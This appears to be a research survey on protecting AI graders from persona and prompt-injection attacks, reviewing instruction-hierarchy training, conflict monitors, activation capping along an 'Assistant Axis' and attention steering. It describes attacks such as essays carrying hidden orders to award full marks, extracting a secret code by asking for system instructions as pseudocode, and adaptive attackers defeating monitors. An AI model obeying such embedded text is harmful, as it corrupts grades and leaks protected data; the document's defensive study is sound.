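The solver is not allowed to keep two instructions that contradict each other. Each instruction's weight depends on B, a large number, and K, the depth of the hierarchy. With B = 100 and K = 2, a system instruction weighs 10,000, a user instruction 100 and a tool instruction 1. The solver therefore drops a user instruction if it conflicts with a system instruction, and keeps both if they don't conflict.

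That last property could be a weakness against personas. If the contradiction check finds no conflict between "apply this rubric" and a request to be a kind teacher, the solver keeps both. The check should catch a direct order to award full marks much more easily.

Running a solver on every request is slow, so Yang and colleagues also used it to label 43,380 training examples, each with an answer that respects the hierarchy and one that violates it. They trained two small models on these examples in three ways. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the good answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The paper's own method, HCAL, adds a term meant to represent the hierarchy. The table shows how well the models followed rules in single exchanges, scored from 0 to 100.

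| Training | Qwen3-4B, no conflict | Qwen3-4B, conflict | Llama-3.1-8B, no conflict | Llama-3.1-8B, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 33.5 | 79.6 | 13.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.5 | 61.6 | 27.0 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 88.3 | 47.6 | 76.3 | 41.9 |
| HCAL | 87.8 | 35.5 | 77.4 | 14.7 |

Plain fine-tuning gave Qwen3-4B its best score when instructions conflicted but badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B's performance in ordinary use. DPO gave both models large gains with only a small loss in this test, but the loss was larger elsewhere. When Llama-3.1-8B had to identify a language and the other instructions agreed with the task, DPO lowered its score from 95.4 to 47.9. DPO also made Qwen3-4B slightly easier to hijack, lowering its safety score under attack from 13.1 to 9.8.

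HCAL's small effect is less surprising in light of its formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives the good and the bad answer, σ the logistic function and τ a constant. The two main terms then reduce to:

Preference term = −log σ((s₁ − s₂) / τ)

Hierarchy term = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

These functions differ only in the constant, so the hierarchy term adds more of the same training signal but no information about which instruction had more authority.

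### Treating the user's message as material

More recent work trains on a conflict that resembles the grader's situation. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, wrote pairs of instructions that each ask the model to process the message containing the other. In one pair, the system prompt asks the model to put the user's message inside a tag, and the user asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system prompt. The right response is the user's sentence inside the tag, with the order in it left unexecuted. If T is the operation that a message asks for, then:

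Right answer = T_system(user message)

Wrong answer = T_user(system message)

A grader should do the same with a submission. It should apply the rubric and treat everything the student wrote as text to be graded, including any sentence that looks like an order or asks the grader to take on a new role.

Chen and colleagues trained models with DPO on 9,544 such conflicts and tested them on four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts. They measured performance under conflict as a share of performance without it. This share rose by an average of 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. Mean performance on eight ordinary measures rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. Adding the conflicts to an existing training set improved results over that set alone by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma.

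One of the four benchmarks, the multilingual test by Moon and colleagues, includes conflicts between personas, but an average over many kinds of conflict doesn't show how the trained models handled personas. The training study also didn't test attackers who adapt their text to the trained model. In a few cases, the models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests they had learned to expect conflicts. A grader with this habit might treat a teacher's legitimate request as more text to grade.

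Training methods also differ in how much weight they give the system prompt and the user. *HIPO* (2026) uses constrained reinforcement learning and compares its method with versions that optimise only for the system prompt or only for the user's satisfaction.

### Finding the failure without retraining

A model can break the instruction hierarchy even when its reasoning is sound. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sorted failures by where they occurred. The model may overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly, or rank them correctly but still give an answer that breaks the higher-priority one. In one example of the last kind, a system prompt forbade the model to reveal a secret code, and the user asked for the system instructions as pseudocode. The model's reasoning mentioned the ban, but the pseudocode it wrote contained the secret code.

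Graders can show a similar gap even without a conflicting user instruction. In Habibullah and colleagues' exam study, a model awarded points in its explanation and then entered a zero.

In a small test, Gemma-4-31B followed its system prompt less often when more exchanges separated the prompt from a conflicting request. The system prompt required English, and a later message asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases with one unrelated exchange in between and in none with eight. Yet when Kariyappa and Suh asked it directly whether the latest message conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

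They turned this ability into two monitors, which both use the same model and need no training. An input monitor checks for conflicts while the model is answering and, if it finds one, has the model start over with a warning. An output monitor reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a rule.

The output monitor cut rule violations by 81% to 99% on Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Attackers who could revise their text up to eight times after seeing the reply succeeded more often. Against them, the input monitor cut the success rate by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, with a smaller reduction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the input monitor had detected the conflict, so the model broke the rule despite the warning.

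On requests without a conflict, these monitors barely changed the quality of the answers, but the median response took 17% longer with the input monitor and 48% longer with the output monitor. Yang and colleagues' DPO training adds no delay, but it lowered several of Llama-3.1-8B's scores on tasks without a conflict.

The input monitor seems better suited to a grader. An output monitor can detect that a reply is in French, but to detect that a mark of 90 is too high, it would have to grade the work again with the same persona text in its input.

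### The Assistant Axis

Hierarchy training should help when a persona comes from someone without the authority to assign it. It doesn't help with a bad persona in the system prompt, and may make the model follow that persona more closely. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked on the persona itself, regardless of who assigned it.

Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each played 275 roles, from reviewer and teacher to ghost and pirate. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that showed the role clearly enough, then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like consultant and analyst. The model's default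 assistant character lay close to the consultant and analyst end.

The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

Assistant Axis = average activations of the default assistant − average activations over all fully played roles

Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human past or a new name. Steering it towards that end made it resist persona jailbreaks. But constant steering also affects answers that need no correction, so Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which acts only when the model falls below a set level:

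h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and τ is the floor. Suppose τ is 10. At position 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds 6 units of v and brings the model back to 10. Despite its name, capping in this case sets only a lower limit on how assistant-like the model can be.

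The jailbreak test used 1,100 prompts, each pairing a harmful question with a system prompt that assigned a harmful persona. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama, the two models for which Lu and colleagues report capping results. With that reduction, roughly 26% to 35% of the attacks would still succeed, many more than without a persona.

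They found no overall loss of ability on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved scores. However, they chose the best of many combinations of layers and floors using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic. None of the three models was a frontier model or used written reasoning.

### Would capping stop a lenient teacher?

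Capping can act on a persona only if the persona moves the model below the floor, and grading roles seem unlikely to do that. The five most assistant-like roles on each model's main direction include evaluator, examiner and reviewer for Qwen; evaluator, reviewer and tutor for Llama; and examiner for Gemma. Teacher is among the five roles most similar to the model's default character for Llama, but not for Qwen or Gemma.

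Leniency may not move the model far from the default assistant either. "Generous" is among the five traits closest to that default on Qwen and Llama, and "supportive" is also among Llama's five. The lenient persona that Laddha and colleagues gave their judges is a supportive teacher who rewards effort. A model playing that teacher could therefore stay within the permitted range while giving marks that the rubric doesn't allow.

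This is an inference from where the roles lie on the axis, since Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers and never asked a capped model to grade anything. Their data show that position on the axis can't fully identify a character. On Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A strict examiner and a lenient one might also share a position.

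Lu and colleagues also set the floor fairly high, near the default assistant's average position, so a lenient teacher persona could fall slightly below it and be pushed towards the assistant. But that push wouldn't necessarily make the grader stricter. In their experiments, steering in this direction made models without assistant training describe themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

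Wu and Henriksson found that gpt-oss-20b, used as a grader, gave higher marks when steered away from "evil". Steering it towards "hallucinating", a trait developers don't want in an assistant, also raised the average score it gave, by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither direction is the Assistant Axis, so these results don't show whether capping would raise marks, lower them or leave them unchanged.

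Capping is also limited in grading because many persona attacks demand a particular mark as well, and a model can obey that demand as an ordinary helpful assistant, without adopting a persona. Capping might help more against a theatrical character, such as the riddle solver that Sahoo and colleagues used on AI reviewers.

The language of the submissions may matter too, because a floor set on English answers might poorly fit an essay in a language with little training data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the assistant's direction in each language with the English Assistant Axis. It reports a similarity of 0.73 for languages with plenty of training data and 0.60 for those with little, where 1 would mean an identical direction. The vector that separates the assistant from opposite characters was also about half as long in the languages with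 little training data.

An experimenter could easily check the main inference by recording a grader's position on the axis while it marks good and bad work, with and without a lenient persona. If the position stays above the floor while the gap between the marks shrinks under the persona, capping can't be the remedy.

### Giving the system prompt more weight

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, left the model's character alone and changed how strongly each message affects its answer. Their method, V-Steer, works inside the model's attention mechanism. Each attention head adds up a value vector v for every token t, multiplied by an attention weight α. V-Steer inserts another factor, m:

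Head output = sum over tokens of α × m × v

By default, m is 3.5 for tokens in the system instruction, 0.25 for tokens in the conflicting user instruction and 1 for everything else. V-Steer makes this change only in heads where the user instruction contributes more to the first token of the reply than the system instruction does. It edits the stored values once, before generation starts, so it slows it by only about 1%.

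On a benchmark of direct conflicts between system and user instructions, three models from the Llama and Qwen families followed the system prompt in less than 18% of cases. V-Steer raised this to between 70% and 92%. With a sentence telling the model that it must always follow the system's rule, compliance reached at most 32%. The benchmark is broader than the four conflicts on which Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, but its conflicts are also simple, such as English versus French.

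V-Steer's gains were smaller on IHEval, which is more varied. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's overall score from 11.4 to 38.3, or to 47.6 when the prompt also explained the hierarchy. An established training method reached 46.5 on the same model. On Qwen2.5-32B, V-Steer with the explanation scored 65.6 and the training method 65.2, so steering can roughly match training without changing the weights.

V-Steer can lower a model's general knowledge score, and the drop depends on how strongly it suppresses the user's text. Zeng and colleagues measured this with a cruder version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. With the default settings, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 82.9% of conflicts, but its general knowledge score fell from 66.1 to 57.6. When they reduced the suppression from 75% to 25%, the score fell only to 64.2, and the model still followed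 the system prompt in 60.6% of conflicts.

This trade-off would be a particular problem for a grader, because the student's work is usually in the user message. Suppressing the whole message would reduce the influence of the work along with that of any persona hidden in it, so the grader might mark an essay it had barely taken into account. The more precise version avoids this but requires knowing which words to suppress. If the operator's software can identify those words reliably, it could delete them before grading instead.

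V-Steer looks more practical when a teacher openly types a persona request next to the essay, because the software could suppress the teacher's message and leave the essay untouched. But the operator would have to decide in advance to ignore all such requests, even when a teacher only wants kinder comments.

### Who has tested what

The table lists what each study tested and the access its method requires. "Not separately" means that the study tested a mixture of attacks or conflicts and did not report a separate result for personas.

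| Method | Tested on evaluators? | Tested on persona attacks? | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable conflicts (Zheng and colleagues) | No | Not separately | Weights, to retrain |
| Solver-labelled training (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | Weights, to retrain |
| Text-processing conflicts (Chen and colleagues) | No | Not separately | Weights, to retrain |
| Input and output monitors (Kariyappa and Suh) | No | No | Ordinary use of the model |
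| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | No | Yes, for harmful content | Activations while it runs |
| V-Steer (Zeng and colleagues) | No | No | Stored values while it runs |
| Trait steering (Wu and Henriksson) | Yes | No | Activations while it runs |

Capping and V-Steer do not change a model's weights, but in practice an operator needs a copy of the weights to run the model and reach its internal activity. A school that rents a commercial model does not have a copy. It can still add a hint about the hierarchy or run a monitor, but training and internal controls are up to the provider.
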